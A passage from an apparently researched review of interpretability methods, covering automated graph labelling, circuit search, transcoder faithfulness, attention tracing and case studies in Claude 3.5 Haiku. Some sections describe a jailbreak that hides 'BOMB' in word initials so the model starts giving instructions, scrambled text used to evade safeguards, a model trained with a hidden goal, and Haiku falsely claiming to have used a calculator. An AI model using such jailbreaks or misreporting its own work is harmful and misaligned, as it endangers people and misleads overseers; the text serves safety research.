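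Language models can now do much of the labelling. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five passages that activate a feature, and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and had it write a short description. The model then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the remaining features in batches, and finally merged or removed groups. Labelling cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with around 585. At those prices, labelling a graph for every token of the transcript would cost between $500 and $6,000.

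The comparison with human work used 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model received the description of a group of features and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 83% with the automatic groups made from the 100 most influential features. In another test, it had to identify passages that activate a group, and it scored about 82% with both kinds of group.

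These tests measure how well a description fits its group, not whether the grouping explains the model's answer. A test on 100 questions about capitals is more informative because the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. The pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the questions. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

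The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. It groups features by their descriptions and ignores their layers, positions in the prompt and the edges between them, all of which a human reader uses.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tests each feature on a set of short additional prompts that vary the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then assign the feature to one of four roles based on its pattern of responses, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. Readers can inspect the rules to see why a feature ended up in a particular group.

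In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process from tracing to description. Their system records how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then groups neurons with similar records, although a person still sets the number of groups. One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's recorded contributions from the description alone.

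On eight groups from the capitals task, predictions based on automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true scores for inputs, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. For outputs, the correlations were 0.81 for automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic system, because it generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on this measure.

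Cheap labelling also lets researchers search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text. At about five cents per graph, this would cost around $50. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs for interest, and the researchers reviewed the top 10 and judged two interesting. One was for a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river.

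The filter saved nearly all of the 1,000 to 2,000 hours that reading 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken. The filter suits a researcher who wants a few good examples, but an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism would have to trust the language model's judgement on the 990 graphs that nobody read.

### Finding circuits for whole tasks

Searches for task circuits require different resources, because they work on a dataset and usually need no replacement model. Their computing time depends mainly on the number of passes through the model. ACDC runs a forward pass for each connection it tests. GPT-2 Small, with only 117 million parameters, has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and MLPs if each head's three inputs count separately. A search can therefore take tens of thousands of passes.

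Edge attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Let e be the activation that travels along a connection on the original prompt and e′ the activation on a corrupted prompt. If L is the measure of the model's performance, the effect of swapping one activation for the other is approximately

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Two forward passes give e and e′ for every connection, and one backward pass gives all the gradients ∂L/∂e, so three passes score all 32,000 connections. However, the formula assumes the effect is linear and scores each connection separately, so it can miss components that matter only in combination.

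*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem. Edge pruning gives every connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trains these weights to remove a chosen share of the connections while keeping the output close to that of the full model. This takes many forward and backward passes and extra memory, but it can run across several GPUs. It has worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small.

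Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used attribution patching to discard connections that clearly don't matter, then applied edge pruning to the rest. They tested this hybrid method on sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Ryan". On one H100, attribution patching alone took 4 seconds, edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and the hybrid took 1,579 seconds.

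Attribution patching was the fastest method but also the least accurate. It scored 0.70 for accuracy against a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, while edge pruning scored 0.77 and the hybrid 0.76. Attribution patching missed some of the attention heads that stop the model from repeating "Dylan", because these heads work by suppressing other heads and so have low individual scores. The hybrid kept them because its first stage discards connections conservatively. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, so the saving may differ on others.

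CircuitLasso, the method from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, runs the model once on each example, without backward passes, and records the activations. It then uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the circuit's connections.

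The researchers tested the method on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per task on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Edge attribution patching took 33.7 seconds, and a more precise version that uses integrated gradients took 49.1. The three methods had similar average numbers of wrong or missing connections, at 3.2, 3.6 and 3.0.

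CircuitLasso never changes an activation, so it can report influence where there is only correlation. In GPT-2 Small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". The researchers think this connection is spurious and arises because the two concepts often appear in the same sentences.

CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma 2 9B to find features that carried information about gender in a system that predicts people's professions from their biographies. SHIFT, a method based on interventions, took 908 seconds. Neither time includes the work of deciding which features were about gender. The experiment ranked features in only one layer, so it doesn't show that CircuitLasso can trace a complete circuit through a model of that size in under two minutes.

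| Method | Passes through the model | Run time on GPT-2 Small (H100) | Average run time on InterpBench (A100) | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per connection tested | – | – | GPT-2 Small |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | 4 s | 33.7 s | GPT-2 Small |
| Edge pruning | Many forward and backward | 2,921 s | – | CodeLlama-13B |
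| Hybrid | As attribution patching, then as edge pruning | 1,579 s | – | GPT-2 Small |
| CircuitLasso | One forward per example, then regression | – | 16.3 s | Gemma 2 9B (features in one layer) |

The two columns of run times come from different tasks and chips, so only times within the same column are comparable.

For a small model, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to tracing many tasks. Attribution patching takes 4 seconds per task, so it could search for circuits for 10,000 tasks in about 11 hours, while edge pruning would take about 11 months on the same chip. But someone would first have to define those tasks and produce suitable prompts for each. Gu and colleagues used 200 examples to find the circuit for a single task and another 200 to validate it.

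Many of these methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt, which requires a hypothesis about what matters. For subject-verb agreement, researchers can easily change "The parents" to "The parent". Arora and colleagues point out that researchers may have no such hypothesis for many interesting behaviours. Their neuron method still found small circuits from the original prompts alone.

### Training models that are easier to trace

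Instead of tracing an ordinary model, developers could train one whose circuits are simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple, hand-designed tasks, they then pruned the model down to the part responsible. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with few enough connections for a person to follow.

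Sparse weights make a model less expensive to trace but more expensive to train and run, so the added expense recurs every time someone uses the model, not only when someone traces it. Making the weights sparser also reduced the models' capability, though larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. The researchers describe sparse models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and think it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method directly to pretrain frontier models.

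They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and to learn general principles from it. They also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model. That would avoid the cost of deploying a sparse model, but researchers would again have to check that the sparse model works the same way as the original.

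Ordinary models may also be getting easier to trace without deliberate effort. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer. Arora and colleagues suggest that this and other changes, which developers adopted to improve performance, may also make neuron activity sparser. If they are right, models could gain some of the benefit of sparsity without losing capability, although their experiments were on models without a mixture of experts.

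## How much of one computation a trace captures

A trace accounts for only part of the computation behind a single output. Ameisen and colleagues measured how large that part is, mostly on an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features.

### Scores for a replacement model and its graphs

The strictest of these tests runs the full replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of every MLP and applies no corrections. On a varied set of prompts resembling pretraining text, its most likely next token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones. The match rate on unfiltered text could be quite different.

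One error early in the run can change the final token, so a mismatch doesn't mean the transcoder missed most of the computation. Even when the tokens match, the two models may have reached them in different ways.

Researchers build attribution graphs from the local replacement model, which always matches the original because they add the transcoder's errors back in. The useful question for a graph is therefore how much it relies on those errors. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to answer it. For completeness, let Iₜ be the influence of node t on the output, and let eₜ be the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes:

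completeness = Σ Iₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σ Iₜ

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from readable nodes rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that most influence the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error node.

| Graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" → "telephone" | Completeness | Replacement score |
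|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues present as representative. Across 260 prompts, they found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved scores the most, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

The two kinds of transcoder have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input is readable at every step, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% is readable after two steps. On a different prompt, the average path from the words to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. A rough calculation with those lengths gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the scores in the table. Much of the cross-layer advantage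 may therefore come from shorter paths, which can skip steps that the original model takes.

Both scores count a feature as readable whether or not anyone understands it. They also come from a small, 18-layer model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the smaller model, so graphs of Haiku may well depend more on error nodes.

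Pruning lowers completeness further, because the input from every discarded node now counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", to four different sizes:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
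| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but it leaves over 40% of the weighted input to its nodes unexplained. The diagrams in published case studies are even smaller and often omit necessary but dull features, such as one for "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams.

### Comparing the graph with the original model

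Completeness and replacement scores describe the stand-in model. To test whether the original model works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues changed its activations and compared the effects with those predicted from the graph.

Researchers removed each feature in the graph for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so features with more influence in the graph tended to have larger real effects. The correlation would be the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large, so it doesn't show that the graph gets their size right. It doesn't test their direction because the comparison used absolute values. Some of the agreement comes from the design of the experiment, which nearly guarantees that direct effects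 match.

The graph's measure of influence also predicted how much removing a feature would change the model's output. It was a better predictor than the feature's activation or its direct connection to the output, which supports using influence to decide what to prune.

A broader test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement fell with each further layer. The direction drifted gradually, but the size of the effect could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders made this worse, even though they can reproduce activations more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen divisors are the cause, since the original model recalculates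 them when its activations change.

These results look worse than those of the published case studies, where most interventions worked as expected, but the tests in the case studies were less demanding. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, then checked whether the output moved in the expected direction. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention. In a graph for another acronym, suppressing a group of features that promotes words with "A" as the second letter had little effect at the standard strength but a clear effect at five times that strength.

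When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirms that these features affect the last digit, but the graph doesn't predict which digit will replace it.

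### Why attention goes where it does

A graph can have high scores and still omit the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, which is accurate but explains very little. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word, because researchers freeze the attention patterns before building the graph.

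A model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The attribution graph shows that the model copied the letter from option B, but not how it identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made the graph essentially useless.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a remedy. An attention head decides how strongly one position should draw on another by computing a score from the residual streams at both. In simplified form,

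score = xᵀWy

where x is the residual stream at the position doing the looking, y is the residual stream at the position it might look at, and W is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Kamath and colleagues write x and y as sums of features, plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, which researchers rank by size.

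Researchers also need to know which heads carried the information along each edge of the graph. This is difficult with transcoders, because an edge can span several layers and pass through a different head in each. If each layer has 16 heads and can also be crossed without going through attention, two features five layers apart have 17⁵ routes between them, or about 1.4 million. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, the effects passing through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which can make the graph harder to interpret and more specific to one prompt.

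With this method, Kamath and colleagues found two stages in the model's computation on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", some attention heads attended to a title before a name and copied over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the input to those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

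The method only partly explained the multiple-choice answer. The relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features, and moving these features to option A or C changed the model's answer to that option. But Kamath and colleagues could not trace in detail how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

They also found an unexpected mechanism when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another set responded when they did not. The researchers had thought the model might first work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

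How much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of the other positions too, so that position's score does not fully explain the attention it gets. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by hand, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

Later work looks for more compact explanations of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. Some represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items in a text belong together. Researchers also released HeadVis, a tool for studying what a head does across a broad range of text, on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They built it partly because a head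 can behave very differently on ordinary text than on the narrow dataset a researcher uses. A label based on the "Aunt Sally" prompt may therefore describe only a small part of what the head does.

### Error nodes and misleading labels

Error nodes can also hide the main part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with irregular capitals and scrambled spelling, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

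The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this, so the transcoder reproduced the model's activations poorly. This is a serious gap for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's training often use unusual text. Average completeness on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how well tracing would work on such an attack.

A larger transcoder reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream partly because the two alternatives they tried produced graphs dominated by error nodes. Tracing the model's own neurons avoids error nodes altogether.

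Even when a transcoder reproduces a feature well, people can misunderstand what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) give an example from the question "What is the color of grass?". Two active features both seemed to be about green, judging by the passages that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

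To test whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. The researchers scaled the rank of the correct feature so that 0 was perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the passages that most activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promoted and its later connections improved the score to 0.355. This small sample suggests that the information people usually rely on to label features is a poor guide to which of several similar features matters for an answer.

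### Suppressed features and self-repair

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model may give an answer because something kept a feature inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the model invents facts about somebody, it may be because its "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active, and inactive features don't appear in the graph.

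The researchers found these features by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. A researcher can then add an inactive feature to the graph and trace what suppressed it. This method needs a good comparison, but part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they can show important features without requiring a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed. That could narrow the search, which would otherwise cover tens of millions of inactive features.

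Statistics over many prompts tend to miss the same features. The connections used in the *Circuits Updates* experiment depend on how often two features are active together. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their connection gets no weight.

Another problem is that a model can compensate for an intervention. If researchers disable one attention head, a later head may take over its function, so the disabled head looks less important than it was. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. Kamath and colleagues think self-repair explains why they had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, which prevented those heads from compensating, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

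Freezing makes it easier to measure what a head contributed to the original answer, but the experiment no longer shows what the model would do if only that head failed. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so their measurements of agreement exclude any repair that works by redirecting attention. Kamath and colleagues leave a fuller study of the hydra effect to future work.

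### Fragile scores and random networks

Task circuits have their own measures, and these depend heavily on experimental details. Arora and colleagues use a common definition of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, such as how much more likely the model makes the correct verb than an incorrect one. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by fixed values, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues also report completeness, but they use the term quite differently from Ameisen and colleagues. They remove the circuit and measure how much performance remains, so the best possible score is 0.

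The choice of replacement values affects two of the three terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole model scores 5. With average activations as the replacement, the circuit scores 4 and the empty model scores 0, so faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8. If using zeros instead lowers the same circuit's score to 2 and the empty model's to −1, faithfulness is 3/6 = 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues note a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that such metrics are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers remove components. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same procedure.

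*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a more basic doubt by showing that interpretability methods can find seemingly meaningful patterns in a network that has learned nothing. In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, an older language model, after all its weights were set at random. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with better than trivial accuracy.

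A standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once easily removes the false correlations in this example, but other cases are harder. The paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random language models, and in which researchers found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting directions scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts.

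*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of these failures to non-identifiability, meaning the evidence fits several explanations equally well. One cause is that a network can contain more than one mechanism that can produce the same output. Removing components one at a time may not distinguish between them, and better statistics alone won't help. The paper recommends more varied interventions, particularly swapping in activations from other prompts. The swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt was one such intervention. However, two incompatible explanations can both fit the results of a set of swaps.

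The paper also recommends applying the same method to networks with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty random networks are enough for a simple test. If the trained network beats all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. For attribution graphs, the most direct version would require training a transcoder for each random network, which would take a lot of compute. Controls that need no retraining, such as randomising a single block of the network, would take less.

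These demands apply to claims about mechanisms, and the paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. An attribution graph that nobody has tested on the original model counts as exploratory work.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

Many of these problems come from using learned features as a stand-in for neurons. If neurons were readable, researchers could skip the stand-in. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons are polysemantic.

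A neuron in a recent language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

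Cammarata thinks many neurons appear to combine unrelated things only because researchers cannot see how their roles developed. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the model had combined two unrelated patterns to save space.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide.

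In a technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

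*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a different reason for optimism. It examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two unrelated questions, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program. Both answers contain the name John, which is what the neuron contributes. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

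In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if every neuron were readable, a whole computation would not be easy to read, because a model uses so many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the increase in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4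 to 6.1.

The post also notes that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, and that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. A more efficient way of choosing neurons reduced this to 12%, so the basic finding still holds, though less strongly.

Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons, roughly 200, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their circuit only had to preserve the model's preference between two forms of a verb, with everything outside it held at average values. The neurons that inneratom-ai counted had to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions on general text. A circuit can therefore be almost perfectly faithful on its chosen measure while containing a tiny fraction of the neurons the model uses on the same words.

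Switching to neurons also does not solve the attention problem. Arora and colleagues freeze attention patterns when they calculate which neurons matter, so their method would not explain why the model attended to "Sally" either.

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test their descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and jailbreaks. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report comes from comparisons with random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a description as broad as "American states" would probably be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones. Tracing neurons on the scrambled request for password-stealing software would avoid the error nodes, but the trace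 would be useful only if the neurons' descriptions still held for text like that.

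## Which behaviours have yielded to tracing in research

Researchers choose which prompts to trace and mostly publish the traces they learned something from, so the published results are a poor guide to how often tracing works. The best-known results are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., March 2025), which also contains what appears to be the only overall success rate anyone has given for attribution graphs.

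### Ten behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When it released the work, Anthropic described it as a study of simple tasks that represent ten important model behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example | What the trace showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in two steps | The capital of the state containing Dallas | A path through Texas, alongside a shortcut |
| Rhyming | The second line of a couplet | Features for possible rhymes, active before the line began |
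| Using several languages | The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | Shared features for the meaning, separate ones for the language |
| Addition | 36 + 59 | Separate paths for the rough size and the last digit |
| Medical diagnosis | What to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure | Features for preeclampsia, which the prompt did not name |
| Recognising names | The sport that Michael Jordan plays | Features for known names, suppressing "can't answer" features |
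| Refusal | An advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia | Features for the danger of mixing the two, leading to refusal |
| A jailbreak | A dangerous word hidden in the initials of other words | Separate paths for the letters, with no sign of the whole word |
| Written reasoning | A hard calculation with an answer suggested by the user | A path leading backwards from the suggested answer |
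| A hidden goal | A version of Haiku trained to have one | Features related to the goal, contributing to the output |

The prompts are short, from a single sentence to a brief exchange, and most are clear-cut. The main medical example, for instance, has an obvious leading diagnosis and symptoms that Lindsey and colleagues call "textbook".

Interventions supported many of the findings. For example, Haiku suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. Decreased appetite fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, which the graph had shown as an alternative diagnosis.

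Other interventions gave less support. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport, and many of the effects on name recognition required unusually strong interventions. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of that mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues put their success rate at about a quarter, but say it is hard to quantify precisely. They chose their case studies from the successes and call them "existence proofs", since each gives evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context but doesn't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They also describe the cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

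### Where the method fails

Even the successful studies contain steps that the graphs could not explain. Some of these steps depend on attention, which the graphs treat as fixed. In the French version of the "small" prompt, the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing attention patterns. The graph can't show this, and the researchers call the case a kind of counterexample to their method.

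Graphs are also bad at explaining why a model did not do something. In the jailbreak, Haiku was asked to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and say how to make one. It wrote "BOMB", started giving instructions, and refused only when it began a new sentence. The graphs helped explain the words Haiku wrote but not why it failed to refuse sooner, because the relevant features were mostly inactive.

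The researchers had to search for those features separately. They guessed that Haiku had represented the bomb and the request for instructions but had not yet combined them into a request to make a bomb. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB", Haiku could refuse immediately, which supports the guess.

A third difficulty is that the graph may omit a computation the model performed. Haiku can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, but when asked to, it gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing, but acknowledge that it could have been doing something their method missed.

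Circuit tracing works best when a behaviour depends on one recognisable token. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so tracing that token is a reasonable way to study the decision to refuse. An argument spread over several paragraphs may have no such token. Its length is also a problem, since Lindsey and colleagues list scaling the graphs to thousands of tokens as an open question in the joint review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia.

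### Missing features and missing mechanisms

In the poem study, tracing found evidence that Haiku planned a rhyme in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, but the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the second line began.

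The researchers then suppressed these features and activated one for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the graphs for the other poems may show no plan either because the model did not plan or because the transcoder had no feature for the words it planned.

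The 70% figure shows that the model can often use a plan that someone inserts, but it doesn't show how often the model makes a plan itself.

Separating the two explanations requires a test that does not depend on the transcoder's features. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets out two standards for such a test. Under the weaker standard, a probe must predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at one position than from those at other positions. The stricter standard requires that replacing those activations with ones from a run aimed at a different rhyme shifts the model's output towards that rhyme.

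Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for newline planning in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, combined with several public transcoders. Steering the models towards a different rhyme worked only at the last token of the prompt or the one before it, next to where the rhyme would appear. In most model-transcoder combinations, the effect was too small to change the text the model wrote.

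Features active at the newline were no more likely to point to the coming rhyme than those active in the middle of a line. But this search would have missed any plan not stored in features that directly promote rhyming words.

Jacopin therefore also ran a test without a transcoder. It replaced the activations at the newline in every layer with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4%, so if these models plan at the newline, the plan rarely affects the rhyme. This is much stronger evidence than an empty graph, though it doesn't rule out a plan stored at other positions.

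Jacopin's study of small models provides little evidence about Haiku, which is far larger. The small models did not rhyme when given bare prompts, and reached a rhyme rate of 78% only after Jacopin gave them lines of verse to continue.

Larger open models differ in how they handle rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, the feature tended to be active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it. Steering the model towards a rhyme worked at both positions. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not on the newline, and steering at the newline did not work. The missing newline activity in Llama therefore probably reflects a real difference in mechanism.

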